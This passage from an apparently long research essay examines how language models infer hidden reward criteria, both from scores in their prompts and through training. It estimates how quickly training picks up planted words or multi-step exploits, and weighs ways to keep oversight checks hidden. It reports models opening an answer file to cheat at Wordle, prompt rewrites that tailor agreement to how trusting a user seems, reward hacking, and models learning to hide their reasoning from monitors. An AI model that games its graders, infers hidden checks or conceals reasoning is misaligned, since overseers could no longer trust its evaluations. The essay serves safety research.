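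*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple form of this, called in-context reinforcement learning. After each response, the researchers added the response and a number labelled "Reward" to the prompt, then repeated the task. The number was the model's only feedback, though the prompt also instructed it to try something new or build on its best attempts. On arithmetic puzzles, creative writing and simulated science experiments, the model's responses improved as the record grew. Performance dropped when the researchers left out the rewards or kept the record short. However, the prompts described the task, so the model didn't have to discover what the number measured.

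### Why a few outcomes can be enough

A model that reads a record of its failures can rule out what it has already tried, which the ideal learner also does but a weight update can't. The model can also change its approach after every outcome instead of once per batch.

A model that sees its scores can design its attempts to reveal the criterion. In the earlier example of a reliable bonus for one of 20,000 words, a model writing ordinary responses needed about 170 attempts on average to earn the bonus for the first time. A model that was free to write lists could try 1,000 words at a time, include the right word after about ten attempts, and identify it with ten more by repeatedly halving the list. If the prompt asked for five sentences about exercise, the lists would fail the visible conditions, so the model would have to give up some reward to find the word.

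A record of past outcomes doesn't state the rule. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) makes this point about card sorting, where a model with the full history in its prompt must still infer the rule from the feedback, and infer it again when the rule changes. The model loses what it learned once the record leaves the prompt, because its weights stay the same.

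### Models and people on the same tasks

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the closest comparison with people in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*. They gave five language models and 120 students the same instructions for a card-sorting task. In each of 64 rounds, the player matched an item to one of four options by colour, shape or number, and learned only whether the match was correct. The rule changed without notice after eight correct matches in a row. Four of the models completed the first rule in fewer rounds than people typically did, and the fifth, DeepSeek-R1, took about as many.

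The same team tested another 120 students on a version of the Iowa Gambling Task, a bandit problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and learns only about the option chosen. Over 80 rounds, the models' share of good choices rose between 1.2 and 2.7 times as fast as people's. This may be partly because every prompt listed the model's earlier choices and their results, while people had to remember theirs. Song, Moeini and colleagues describe language models in earlier bandit studies as often needing special help and still falling short of standard algorithms.

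Other experiments found no learning. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), models sorted cards much less accurately than people and did not improve as they received more feedback on a rule. In *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025), people made fewer errors over successive trials with an invented language, but GPT-4o and o3-mini did not. GPT-4o did learn in the experiments by Li, Zhang and colleagues, so the age of the models can't fully explain why the results differ. The task and the way the prompt presents it probably matter too.

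When only two rules are possible, a single outcome can be enough to tell which one applies. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, had people and models learn whether to answer "left" or "right" to each of four nonsense words. All the correct answers reversed at times, without warning. A learner who treats each word separately has to relearn all four, but one who recognizes the reversal can correct the other three after a single error. In the sessions that showed this kind of inference, people answered the next word correctly more than 90% of the time and models about 80%.

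These percentages are high partly because Zeng and Wang selected the sessions by accuracy on that same answer. The frequency of such sessions is a better measure of the difference, and they were significantly rarer in models than in people. Larger open models showed this inference more often than smaller ones.

### Testing a rule and stating it

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, tested GPT-4 on 112 hidden rules about the size, colour and shape of objects. For each rule, GPT-4 labelled about 75 objects in 25 small sets, and saw the correct labels for all earlier sets. On the 34 simpler rules, such as "circle or blue", it labelled 98.7% of the last quarter of objects correctly, compared with 93.2% for people. On rules that depended on the other objects in the set, such as "the only blue object", it scored 73.7% and people scored 79.2%.

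When the researchers also asked GPT-4 to state the rule, its final statement was correct for only 44% of the simpler rules and none of the others. Its labels for the simpler rules agreed with its own stated rules 96% of the time, which is partly to be expected because the prompt asked for the rule before the labels. GPT-4 usually stated the rule it was using, but that rule was often only an approximation of the real one. The loan model, by contrast, followed its rule almost perfectly and gave other reasons.

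A model can also choose poor tests. In Wason's 1960 experiment, people saw the numbers 2-4-6 and proposed other triples to work out the rule behind them. Many tested only triples that fitted their current guess, such as 8-10-12 for "increasing even numbers", and so never discovered that any increasing numbers would do. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave similar problems to eleven models, counting versions with and without written reasoning separately, and let each test up to 45 triples.

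Success rates ranged from 6% for a small Qwen3 model without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the games where they found the rule, the models that reason before answering needed about 7 to 12 tests on average, which is close to the 12 to 20 outcomes people needed in the card experiments. Of Wason's 29 participants, 21 eventually found the rule, but their success rate isn't comparable to the models' because they faced a single rule and the models faced many.

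Models that more often tested triples their guess ruled out also tended to succeed more often. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) likewise found that relying on confirming tests strongly predicted failure. Jhaveri and colleagues reduced this reliance with instructions, such as telling the model to try a triple opposite to the last one in some respect. Such instructions raised the reasoning models' average success rate from 42% to 56%.

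Players in these games lose nothing when the answer is "no". An agent working for a score loses reward whenever a test fails, so it has less reason to question a rule that already earns reward. The same was true of the icon players who believed that both red and circle mattered.

### Learning unfamiliar games

Newer benchmarks use games with invented rules, so that a model can't succeed by recalling a famous psychology experiment. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has 20 text games, including one in which stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. A model played each game five or ten times, reading descriptions of what its actions did and receiving a score at the end.

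| Player | Best score | Average score | Improvement per game played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 5.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 6.3 |
| Best person | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.3 |
| Best five people | 75.1 | 47.1 | 4.6 |

The best person reached a higher peak and improved faster than any model. But the table lists only the people with the highest peaks, and Opus 5.5 beat the average of the best five on all three measures. The strongest models of late 2026 therefore learn such games about as quickly as very good human players. The descriptions during play also gave clues to the rules, so neither group learned from scores alone.

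On the same benchmark, Kimi K3 scored 16.9 points higher in its last few games than in its first few when the prompt included earlier games. Without them, the difference was 0.3 points. Kimi K3 did better with the full record of earlier games than with summaries or lessons in its place, but Claude Opus 5 scored higher with two methods that drew lessons from earlier games than with the full record.

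Models are still weak at exploring. Li, Qiu and colleagues found that people tried more varied strategies, while models often kept repeating one that partly worked. *DiG-bench* (2026) tested models on 70 games about discovering rules, and the best model, Claude Opus 5, beat 50. At least one person beat each game on a first attempt, though this doesn't show how an average person would do. The gap was wider in *UltraHorizon* (2025), where 33 people exploring hidden rules averaged 26.5 points and the best model averaged 14.3.

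### Finding a hidden way to win

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* tested whether a model would discover a way to win that the designers regarded as cheating. The models played Wordle, in which the player has a few attempts to guess a five-letter word. They could also browse a set of files without using up a guess, and one of the files contained the answer. Each model played 20 sequences of ten games, with all its earlier games still in the prompt.

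Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro all found the file in some sequences, often only after several wins and losses. Once a model had opened the file, it almost always opened it again in later games of the same sequence. In one case, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that the file had worked in the previous game and considered whether the same approach would work again.

Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 never opened the file in these sequences. In a separate test, both always opened it when the prompt gave its location and never did when they had to search for it. They therefore seem to have failed because they didn't look for the file, rather than because they were reluctant to cheat.

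Ten games is very few outcomes, but the models could get the answer by reading the file once, without having to infer a rule from wins and losses. The outcomes may have mattered mainly because they gave the models a reason to look around, since the models cheated more often when the games were harder.

### Prompts that spell out what the reward favours

Developers can also use rewards to improve a model's instructions without changing its weights. In GEPA, for example, a language model repeatedly rewrites the instructions to raise the reward that another model receives for following them. Anything this process learns about the reward reaches the second model only as text, so a person can read it.

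Researchers have compared GEPA with weight training on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one task, simulated users asked about dubious ideas, and the reward favoured agreeing with trusting users and correcting sceptical ones. GEPA produced instructions to check the user's history for signs of trust and choose a position accordingly. Models whose weights were trained on the same reward very rarely mentioned this distinction in their reasoning. Across the three tasks, most instructions that led to frequent exploitation described the exploit, while weight-trained models that exploited the reward about as often mentioned it less consistently.

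The comparison somewhat favours GEPA, because the researchers chose tasks that a weight-trained model could exploit without reasoning about it in writing. Instructions can also omit an exploit that the model already uses without being told. In two of the three tasks, weight training earned more reward than any set of instructions, so some of what the weight-trained model learned may be hard to put into words.

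Written lessons can also be wrong. In one game that Li, Qiu and colleagues designed, players combine ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, a method that rewrites its own prompt added a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked. Such a prompt contains inferences about what is rewarded, which may differ from what is actually rewarded.

### When an agent sees its scores during training

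A model can learn from its prompt and through weight updates in the same training run if each rollout is a long task with visible scores. If an agent makes 20 attempts per rollout, each with a 1 in 500 chance of satisfying a hidden criterion, about 4% of rollouts contain at least one success, compared with 0.2% if each rollout were a single attempt. The first success still takes 500 attempts on average, but an agent that notices the higher score can repeat what it did for the rest of the rollout. If the final reward reflects these repeated successes, the weight update reinforces them along with the first.

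What a model stores in its weights should depend on how much the criterion varies between training tasks. If every task rewards the same feature, the model can learn to produce it on the first attempt, without seeing a score. If the feature changes from task to task, no fixed habit works everywhere, so training favours experimenting and adjusting to the scores. Song, Moeini and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network trained on many tasks later learned new bandit problems from its prompt, even when the best options were the opposite of those in training.

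Fine-tuning can also improve how a model searches. Jhaveri and colleagues trained models to imitate the behaviour that their improved prompts had produced. The models then searched better without those prompts, including in a different task, where they had to work out which objects activate a machine. The models learned from examples instead of rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly reward-based training would produce the same improvement.

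## An estimate of when a training run picks up a hidden criterion

A model that can read its past scores may find a rule in about ten attempts. When rewards reach it only through weight updates, the time depends on how often it already satisfies the criterion and on how far each update moves it. Nobody can yet calculate the second quantity from a model's design, but a short pilot run can measure it. An estimate then takes five steps:

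1. Sample the untrained model on the training prompts and count the responses that satisfy the hidden criterion. This gives the baseline rate.
2. With the same model and settings, reward a common feature and record how many steps it takes to reach half of the responses.
3. Scale that number to the hidden criterion's baseline rate, once with the square-root formula for large groups and once with its version for small groups. The results are an early and a late estimate.
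4. Adjust both for whatever differs from the pilot, such as the size and reliability of the bonus, the share of prompts to which the criterion applies, and how much the stated task still has to teach.
5. Multiply by the number of rollouts per step to get outcomes.

### Testing the formula on the planted words

The third step uses the formula derived earlier from the group-relative advantage. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reached the same equation for the share of correct answers. Prime Intellect's forest stories are a fair test of the formula because only the hidden word earned reward. The table gives predictions for the other four words, using "midnight" as the pilot. The group size in these runs isn't certain, so the last column gives the predictions for groups of eight.

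| Word | Steps observed | Predicted, large groups | Predicted, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| Midnight | 18 | 18 (pilot) | 18 (pilot) |
| Ocean | 44 | 33 | 53 |
| Copper | 45 | 41 | 79 |
| Tuesday | More than 100 | 57 | 149 |

Two of the three rare words reached half of the stories, both between the two predictions. The third, "Tuesday", was at 47.7% after 100 steps and was probably about to do the same. The idealized update that Wang, Zhang and colleagues used for their forecasts is much less accurate here, predicting about 20 steps for all three words.

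Poorly measured baseline rates could explain the prediction errors among the rare words. If the true rate of "ocean" was 0.27% instead of 0.47%, the large-group formula predicts the observed 44 steps. If the true rate of "Tuesday" was 0.05%, the prediction would be about 103 steps, and a word that rare still has a 27% chance of appearing in the 640 stories that Prime Intellect seems to have sampled. The pilot's baseline rate is also uncertain, since ten appearances of "midnight" are compatible with a true rate from about 0.75% to 2.9%. That uncertainty alone puts the prediction for "ocean" between 23 and 46 steps.

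"Forgotten" appeared in about 50 stories, so it needs another explanation. Training often starts with deliberately small updates. Deng and colleagues, for instance, raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. A fixed delay of six steps would fit both "forgotten" and "midnight". But it would lower the large-group predictions for "ocean" and "copper" to about 28 and 33, so small groups would have to account for more of the slowness of rare words. Five single runs can't separate these explanations, especially if identical runs vary by 40%, as they seem to have done in Deng and colleagues' experiments.

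### How much the other inputs matter

Prime Intellect concluded that no word is too rare to learn, but Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found a limit at a much higher starting rate in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They rewarded models for producing one particular movie quote, word for word. A model with 7 billion weights, which produced the quote about 3.5% of the time at the start, showed no visible progress for 40 steps and then learned it. A model with 1.7 billion weights, which started at about 0.5%, never did. "Copper" started out rarer than the quote was for the smaller model, yet took 45 steps to learn. The same starting rate can lead to different results because a quote of more than a dozen words is harder to fit into a response than a single word, and the reward for the quote also penalized length.

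When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for text that resembled the quote, models could learn the quote even from a negligible baseline rate, because near misses received some reward. An estimate should therefore use the baseline rate of the least demanding behaviour that raises the reward.

The size of the bonus had less effect than the theory suggests for a bonus added to varying scores, where halving it should double the time. Wang, Hao and colleagues trained their health model with three sizes of bonus for particular words:

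| Bonus | Onset step | Steps from 20% to 60% of high-scoring responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 133 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 18 |
| 1.0 | 70 | 20 |

Halving the bonus from 1.0 to 0.5 delayed onset by only 30%, and by 15% for the three-part format in instruction-following tasks. A developer who makes a hidden bonus smaller therefore delays onset, but less than proportionally.

Reliability matters more, and the kind of error makes a large difference. Rad and colleagues measure a grader's reliability as

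J = share of qualifying responses rewarded − share of other responses rewarded

and estimate that learning takes roughly twice as long when J is 0.5 as when it is 1. For rare features, their equation gives a less uniform answer. If the grader misses half of the qualifying responses but never rewards others, learning takes only about 1.4 times as long. A grader that rewards every qualifying response and half of the others also has a J of 0.5, but it makes a feature with a 1% baseline rate take more than five times as long and one with a 0.1% baseline rate 16 times. Even 5% of mistaken rewards would almost quadruple the time for the rarer feature. The undeserved rewards vary at random within each group, and a rare feature has to stand out against that variation.

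In Rad and colleagues' experiments, a model with 3 billion weights got better at programming when J was positive and worse when J was negative. These results support the predicted direction of change more than the predicted speed.

The onset for "silver" ranged from 38 to 77 steps, depending on how the visible conditions counted in the stated task, so it is reasonable to allow for a factor of two. The number of distinct prompts also matters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training on a random fifth of the prompts sped up all of training, including the exploitation of an AI judge, although the gains carried over less well to new prompts.

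### People, ideal learners and models compared

The table below puts the main results into outcomes. The sources define "learned" differently, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Learner and task | Source | Learned when | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, simple card rules | Trabasso and Bower | Errors stop | About 12 to 20 |
| Ideal learner, the same cards | Calculation | One of ten rules remains | 3 or 4 |
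| Reasoning models that see their results, number rules | Jhaveri and colleagues | The model finds the rule | About 7 to 12, in successful games |
| Ideal learner, loan rule | Calculation | One of 14 rules remains | About 4 |
| 7B model in training, loan rule | *Do models say what they learn?* | 99.5% of decisions follow the rule | Up to about 19,200 |
| 1B model in training, planted words | Prime Intellect | Half of the stories contain the word | 1,408 to more than 12,800 |
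| 8B models in training, "absolutely" | Bhaskar and colleagues | Half of the responses contain the word | Between 20,480 and 51,200 |
| 4B model in training, replaceable test | *Steering RL Training* | Exploits outnumber correct solutions | 20,480 to 25,600 |

The 14 loan rules come from splitting each of the seven characteristics in two and letting either half be the approved one. An ideal learner with that list needs about four applicants. The model didn't have the list and needed up to several thousand times as many outcomes.

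Most of the gap disappears if we count changes of behaviour instead of outcomes. The model that learned "forgotten" had 11 weight updates, and a student sorting cards has 12 to 20 chances to switch rules.

### Estimate for an arbitrary word

Suppose a hidden bonus rewards a word that appears in one response in 1,000, and each step uses 128 rollouts. The first response with the word arrives after about eight steps on average, but one run in twenty takes more than 23. Scaling from the results for "midnight", we can estimate that half of the responses will contain the word after 73 steps with large groups, or 236 with groups of eight, which is roughly 9,000 to 30,000 rollouts.

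These numbers assume Prime Intellect's unusually high learning rate and a reward that depends only on the hidden criterion. Under less favourable settings, "absolutely" took 20 to 30 times as many outcomes as the same scaling predicts from its baseline rate in the model that answered directly. A similar slowdown would raise the estimate for the rare word to about 190,000 to 900,000 outcomes. Many experimental runs would end before that, making the word look impossible to learn.

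A pilot run removes most of this uncertainty because it directly measures the effects of the learning rate and the competing scores. The remaining uncertainty comes from error in the baseline rate. If a word occurs once in 1,000 responses, finding ten examples takes about 10,000 samples, and even then the estimated rate could easily be off by a third.

### Estimate for a rule about the input

When a reward depends on an attribute of the input, the model can often already produce the right behaviour. The loan model could already approve and reject applicants, and about half of its decisions would have satisfied the nationality rule by chance, but it had to learn which applicants to approve and which to reject.

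The square-root formula is symmetrical, so going from 50% to 99% takes as long as going from 1% to 50%. By the same formula, a model going from 50% to 99.5% passes 90% after about a fifth of the time. If the loan model took the full 150 steps to follow the rule almost perfectly, it would have reached 90% after roughly 29 steps, or 3,600 outcomes. A range of 4,000 to 20,000 outcomes therefore seems reasonable for an attribute that every prompt mentions. Both ends of that range could be several times higher, because that experiment's batch size is uncertain.

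An attribute that matters in only 5% of prompts would need up to 20 times as many outcomes, or 80,000 to 400,000, if the model learned nothing useful from the other prompts. Learning from those prompts can also interfere with learning the attribute. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, rewarded models for judging whether a program was correct. The verdict "correct" always earned a fixed reward, while "buggy" earned a different one only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed. The model therefore had to choose between a safe false verdict and a riskier true one when a program was buggy.

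Their theory treats the update as a sum of pushes from the two kinds of program. To first order, training makes the model more honest about buggy programs when

(success rate of bug reports × reward for a valid report) ÷ reward for "correct" > 1 + κ

where κ is the pull from correct programs, on which the safe verdict happens to be right. This pull is strong at first and fades once the model answers almost all correct programs the same way. In runs where honesty only just paid, the models consequently drifted towards calling buggy programs correct before they recovered, and on code the honest share fell almost to zero. When the expected reward for a bug report was three times that of the safe verdict, the opposite happened, and both code models ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy.

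Early behaviour is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will learn a conditional rule. A developer who stopped one of those runs during the dip would conclude that the model was learning the opposite of what the reward favoured. The spread of goblins beyond the Nerdy personality looks like the same kind of spillover.

### Estimate for a flaw that takes several actions to exploit

This estimate starts from the replaceable test in the table above, which has a baseline rate of 0.09%. Suppose a flaw takes three separate actions to exploit, such as finding a file, changing it and restarting a program. If each action occurs in one rollout in 20, independently of the others, all three occur in one rollout in 8,000, about a seventh of the replaceable test's rate. Square-root scaling then gives 55,000 to 69,000 outcomes, and scaling with 1/p0 gives 147,000 to 184,000. At 256 rollouts per step,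 the full range is about 215 to 720 steps.

The estimate depends heavily on the first assumption. If each action occurs in one rollout in 100, the full exploit occurs in one in a million. The first example would then take about 3,900 steps to appear, so in practice the run would never learn the exploit.

Independence is the weaker assumption, though, because an agent that has opened a test file is more likely to edit it than one that hasn't. Some steps in an exploit also help with the honest task. Reading the tests, for example, may help a model write a correct program. If it does, ordinary training makes that step more common, which makes the full exploit more likely.

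Agents' measured rates of exploitation don't fall steadily as tasks get longer either. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested agents on tasks of two to seven chained steps and found that exploitation generally rose with length. It jumped at five steps, where the tasks began to include work the agents could not check themselves. Rates were clearly higher in models trained mainly by reinforcement learning to reason, and close to zero in models with broader safety training. Task length is not the same as exploit length, but the result shows why multiplying small probabilities can badly underestimate the baseline rate. It is safer to count complete exploits in a large sample of the agent's own attempts. If the sample contains none, it gives only a lower limit on when the training run will pick up the criterion.

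### Does a larger model learn faster?

Larger models do learn stated tasks from fewer examples. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion weights on mathematics problems and described their learning efficiency as

efficiency = maximum ÷ (1 + N0 ÷ N)

where N is the number of weights and N0 is the size at which efficiency reaches half its maximum. The gains became noticeably smaller beyond 32 billion weights. Llama 3 models followed the same pattern.

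The evidence on hidden criteria shows no such advantage for larger models. "Silver" spread almost equally fast in models with 1 and 3 billion weights. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights answered medical questions for a weak AI grader. The larger models gave better answers, but the share of newly credited points that a panel of stronger graders rejected grew at a similar rate in all three. Deng and colleagues' simulator also transferred well from a small model to one nearly seven times larger, once it was given the larger model's starting rates.

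Model size probably matters mainly through its effect on the other inputs. A larger model may think of a grader flaw more often, which raises the baseline rate, or learn the stated task sooner, which leaves the hidden bonus as the main source of variation in reward. Both would speed up learning of the hidden criterion. A larger model may also solve so many problems honestly that an exploit adds little reward, which would slow that learning. The published comparisons cover only models far smaller than the strongest ones of 2026.

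### What carries over from human learning

The order in which people find rules is a better guide to how models learn than the speed at which people find them. People first find the rules they are most likely to consider, and similarly, training first makes more common the features a model is most likely to produce. Complex rules and unreliable rewards slow both people and models, though the effect on a model depends heavily on whether the grader withholds deserved rewards or gives undeserved ones.

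A feature that people find obvious may be rare in a model's responses, so a developer who wants to know which of several criteria a model will learn first should sample its responses instead of asking colleagues. People's ability to eliminate hypotheses has no counterpart in reward training.

Nobody seems to have fitted psychologists' models of rule learning to a language model's training run. The closest work, *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025), uses cognitive models to track what language models implicitly learn about complex rewards during reinforcement learning, but it studies trade-offs between values rather than the search for a rule. A natural next experiment would be to fit incremental value learning (the Rescorla-Wagner rule) and serial hypothesis testing to the saved rollouts of a run with a planted criterion. If training works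 as the theory describes, incremental value learning should fit much better than it did for the icon players, and hypothesis testing should add almost nothing to the fit unless the model reasons about its grader in writing.

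## What this implies for keeping oversight criteria hidden

Developers sometimes want to check a model for something without teaching it to pass the check. For example, a company training a coding model may look for rigged tests in its solutions, and this check is most informative if the model has had no chance to adapt to it. How long a criterion stays hidden depends mainly on how information about it reaches the model.

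| What the developer does with the criterion | What can leak to the model | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uses it to set the reward | Enough to change the model's behaviour completely | From about 1,400 outcomes for a common word to perhaps 900,000 for a rare one |
| Uses it only to decide which runs or checkpoints to keep | At most one bit per pass/fail decision | One decision per run or checkpoint |
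| Only measures it | Nothing, until someone acts on the result | Depends on how often people act on it |
| Describes it in text that the model reads | The whole criterion | No outcomes needed |

### Criteria that set the reward

Keeping the wording of a criterion secret achieves little once the criterion sets the reward, because the criterion can be inferred from the scores. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) tested how much of a criterion a model can recover this way. The researchers started with a reward model whose preferences nobody had written down. A second model proposed rubrics (written lists of grading criteria), and a third used each rubric to choose the better response in each pair. The second model earned more reward when those choices agreed with the reward model's, and its prompt included feedback on earlier attempts.

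For a reward model trained on ordinary users' preferences, the rubrics eventually predicted its choice in about 76% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. An ordinary training run doesn't reward a model for describing its grader, so the model may end up with much less explicit knowledge of it. But a learner that looks for this information can find a good deal of it in the scores.

Developers could change the criterion before the model learns it. A rewarded word that starts in one of every 1,000 responses would need roughly 9,000 to 30,000 rollouts to reach half of them, by the earlier estimate, so switching to an unrelated word every 1,000 rollouts would keep most of the words rare. But real replacement criteria tend to resemble each other, and training keeps rewarding whatever they share. Returning to an old criterion is also risky, since Beigi and colleagues' model resumed sustained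 exploiting within 22 steps when the flawed tests returned. Frequent changes might also favour general reasoning about reward over fixed habits, as the toy model of varied training suggests.

Limiting the feedback has a similar drawback. Applying a check to only one prompt in 20 could make learning up to 20 times slower, but it would weaken the check's good effects just as much, because a reward can't encourage a behaviour without carrying information about it.

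### Criteria that only decide which models to keep

A developer can leave the criterion out of the reward and use it only to accept or reject finished models. Picking the best of eight checkpoints conveys at most three bits about the criterion, whereas a single training step with 128 yes/no rewards can convey up to 128 bits.

An essay, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, uses a numerical example to explain why this matters. Suppose that only 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, one that has the goals its developer intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned model is enough to make it pass. If the developer rewards passing the test, nearly every model will pass, and probably still only about 10% will be aligned. If the developer instead tests each model after training, discards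 those that fail and starts again with another idea, then

chance that a passing model is aligned = (0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

Only 18% of models pass, so getting one that passes takes five or six training runs on average. Adding a second, independent test of the same quality would raise the chance to 90% but require about 11 runs.

The benefit of discarding models that fail the test depends on how good the test is and how often the alignment ideas work. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned. A commenter added that the ideas probably succeed or fail together. If alignment is so hard that none of them works, discarding models won't help.

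The calculation also assumes that each new model is a fresh random draw. As the essay acknowledges, developers usually adjust their next attempt based on how earlier models scored. Each adjustment carries some information about the test into the next model, even though no reward depended on the test.

### How many decisions a hidden test can support

Statisticians face the same problem when they reuse a holdout, a set of data kept apart to check conclusions. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples. Every example had 10,000 attributes and a label chosen at random, so no method could predict the labels better than chance. The analyst kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined the 500 strongest to make predictions. These were right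 for 63% of holdout examples but only about half of new ones.

Their solution, the reusable holdout, limits what the analyst learns from each check. Software computes each result on both the training data and the hidden data. If the two results are close, it returns the training result, which the analyst already has. If they differ, it returns the hidden result with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The number of safe queries can grow exponentially with the number of hidden cases, n, as long as the number of discrepancies grows more slowly than n².

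A simpler version answers only "pass" or "fail" and allows a budget of failures

B ≤ τ² × n ÷ ln m

where m is the number of queries and τ is the error the analyst can tolerate. Suppose a company has 10,000 hidden prompts, wants to check 1,000 checkpoints, and can tolerate an error of five percentage points. The budget is then 0.05² × 10,000 ÷ ln 1,000 = 3.6, so the company should replace the prompts after three failures. This is very cautious, because it keeps the chance of a misleading result for any one checkpoint below one in ten billion. If the company accepts a 1% chance of a misleading result anywhere in the series, the same reasoning allows five failures.

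Failures use up the budget because they are rare and therefore informative. The proof counts the possible sequences of answers, and few sequences are possible when nearly every answer is "pass". More generally, k yes/no answers can multiply the chance of an unlikely coincidence by at most 2^k. If a developer draws a hidden word at random from a list of 20,000, the chance that someone can name it after ten answers is at most 2^10 ÷ 20,000, or about 5%. After 15 answers, the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

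*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a similar method for machine-learning competitions, in which teams submit predictions repeatedly and see how they score on hidden cases. The method publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, a team's published score can improve only about 20 times. By Blum and Hardt's way of counting, 1,000 submissions would reveal at most about 360 bits. Publishing the exact score of every submission on 4,000 hidden cases could reveal about 12,000 bits.

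| Method | How the largest possible error grows with k submissions and n hidden cases |
|---|---|
| Publishing every score | √(k ÷ n) |
| The Ladder | (log(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3) |
| Lower limit for any method | √(log k ÷ n) |

If the organizers publish every score, four times as many submissions can double the error, and the scores may become meaningless once there are about as many submissions as hidden cases. With the Ladder, extra submissions hardly increase the error. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real competition through the Ladder and got nearly the same ranking as the ordinary method. Withholding most of the scores therefore did little harm, though the teams in that competition had hardly overfitted. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, later used randomness to reduce the error from around n^(−1/3) to around n^(−0.4), where n is the number of hidden cases. For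 10,000 cases, ignoring constants, the error drops from 4.6 to 2.5 percentage points.

The Ladder can handle so many submissions because it tracks only the best score. For methods that must answer every query, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes a limit of about n² queries for a test with n cases, or 100 million for 10,000 cases. The limit rests on standard cryptographic assumptions and applies to methods that run in a reasonable time. It assumes a determined adversary chooses the queries, so a merely careless developer may get more use out of a test.

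A hidden test becomes unreliable sooner when several teams share it. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of hidden cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds. If ten teams at a company each track their own score on the same hidden test, the test might likewise need ten times as many cases.

These guarantees cover only the particular cases in a test, not the criterion used to grade them. If every new set of programming problems comes with the same flawed check, a model that exploits the flaw will pass the new problems too, and the reusable holdout will show no discrepancy.

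### Measures that nobody feeds back

If nothing in training depends on a measure, a model can't learn about it from rewards. The complete test suite was such a measure in Beigi and colleagues' main runs.

Information about a hidden measure starts to leak into training when people act on the measure. If a developer notices that exploiting has increased, changes the training prompts and retrains repeatedly until the measure improves, the developer has selected the final model partly for its score on that measure. But a measure that could never change a decision would be useless, so a realistic policy is to act on it rarely and in simple ways, such as stopping a run, and to count those decisions toward a fixed limit.

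*when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the essay on misalignment detectors, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others when held back from it. The choice affects how well a developer can measure alignment and how much retraining costs. Adding a good measure to the reward may improve the model, but the developer then loses an independent way to check whether it did. Training against a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning carries a further risk, because it can teach the model to conceal its reasoning while it continues to exploit its grader (Rogero 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*).

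### Criteria that the model can read about

A model can learn a criterion from a written description, without seeing which outputs are rewarded. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up articles, memos and chat logs that described these errors. They then used examples and reinforcement learning to teach the model to exploit 47 of them, but neither stage rewarded it for exploiting the other five.

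The documents alone hardly changed how often the model exploited the errors. But as training rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of them, it also began to exploit the other five. It didn't need feedback on those five because it had read about them in the documents.

The model also learned to use descriptions that appeared only in its prompt. In one test, the prompt contained a question about a new solar panel and several news articles, including one claiming that reward models favor code blocks. The model put its answer in an unnecessary code block. To rule out general suggestibility, the researchers also tested articles that described the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians. The trained model was more likely to follow a preference attributed to reward models than one attributed to another group, while the original model showed almost no difference.

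When the researchers skipped the documents and kept the rest of the training, both effects were much weaker. The model got most of the information from the documents and learned to act on it through the rewards.

The researchers designed the training to produce this result, so the result doesn't show how often the same thing would happen by accident. The o3 experiment suggests that ordinary training can have a similar effect, since later checkpoints increasingly followed documents about what the grader would reward. A paper or leaked memo about a company's grader could therefore reveal a criterion to a later model trained on that document.

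Developers can search their training data for such leaks. Marks and colleagues asked four teams to work out what was wrong with their model. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found the documents, and one team did so after 90 minutes of work by one person. The fourth team could only send the model questions, and failed after more than 70 hours of combined work. Most keyword searches for particular errors didn't find the documents, but searches by meaning often did. A developer who wrote the hidden criterion would already know what to search for.

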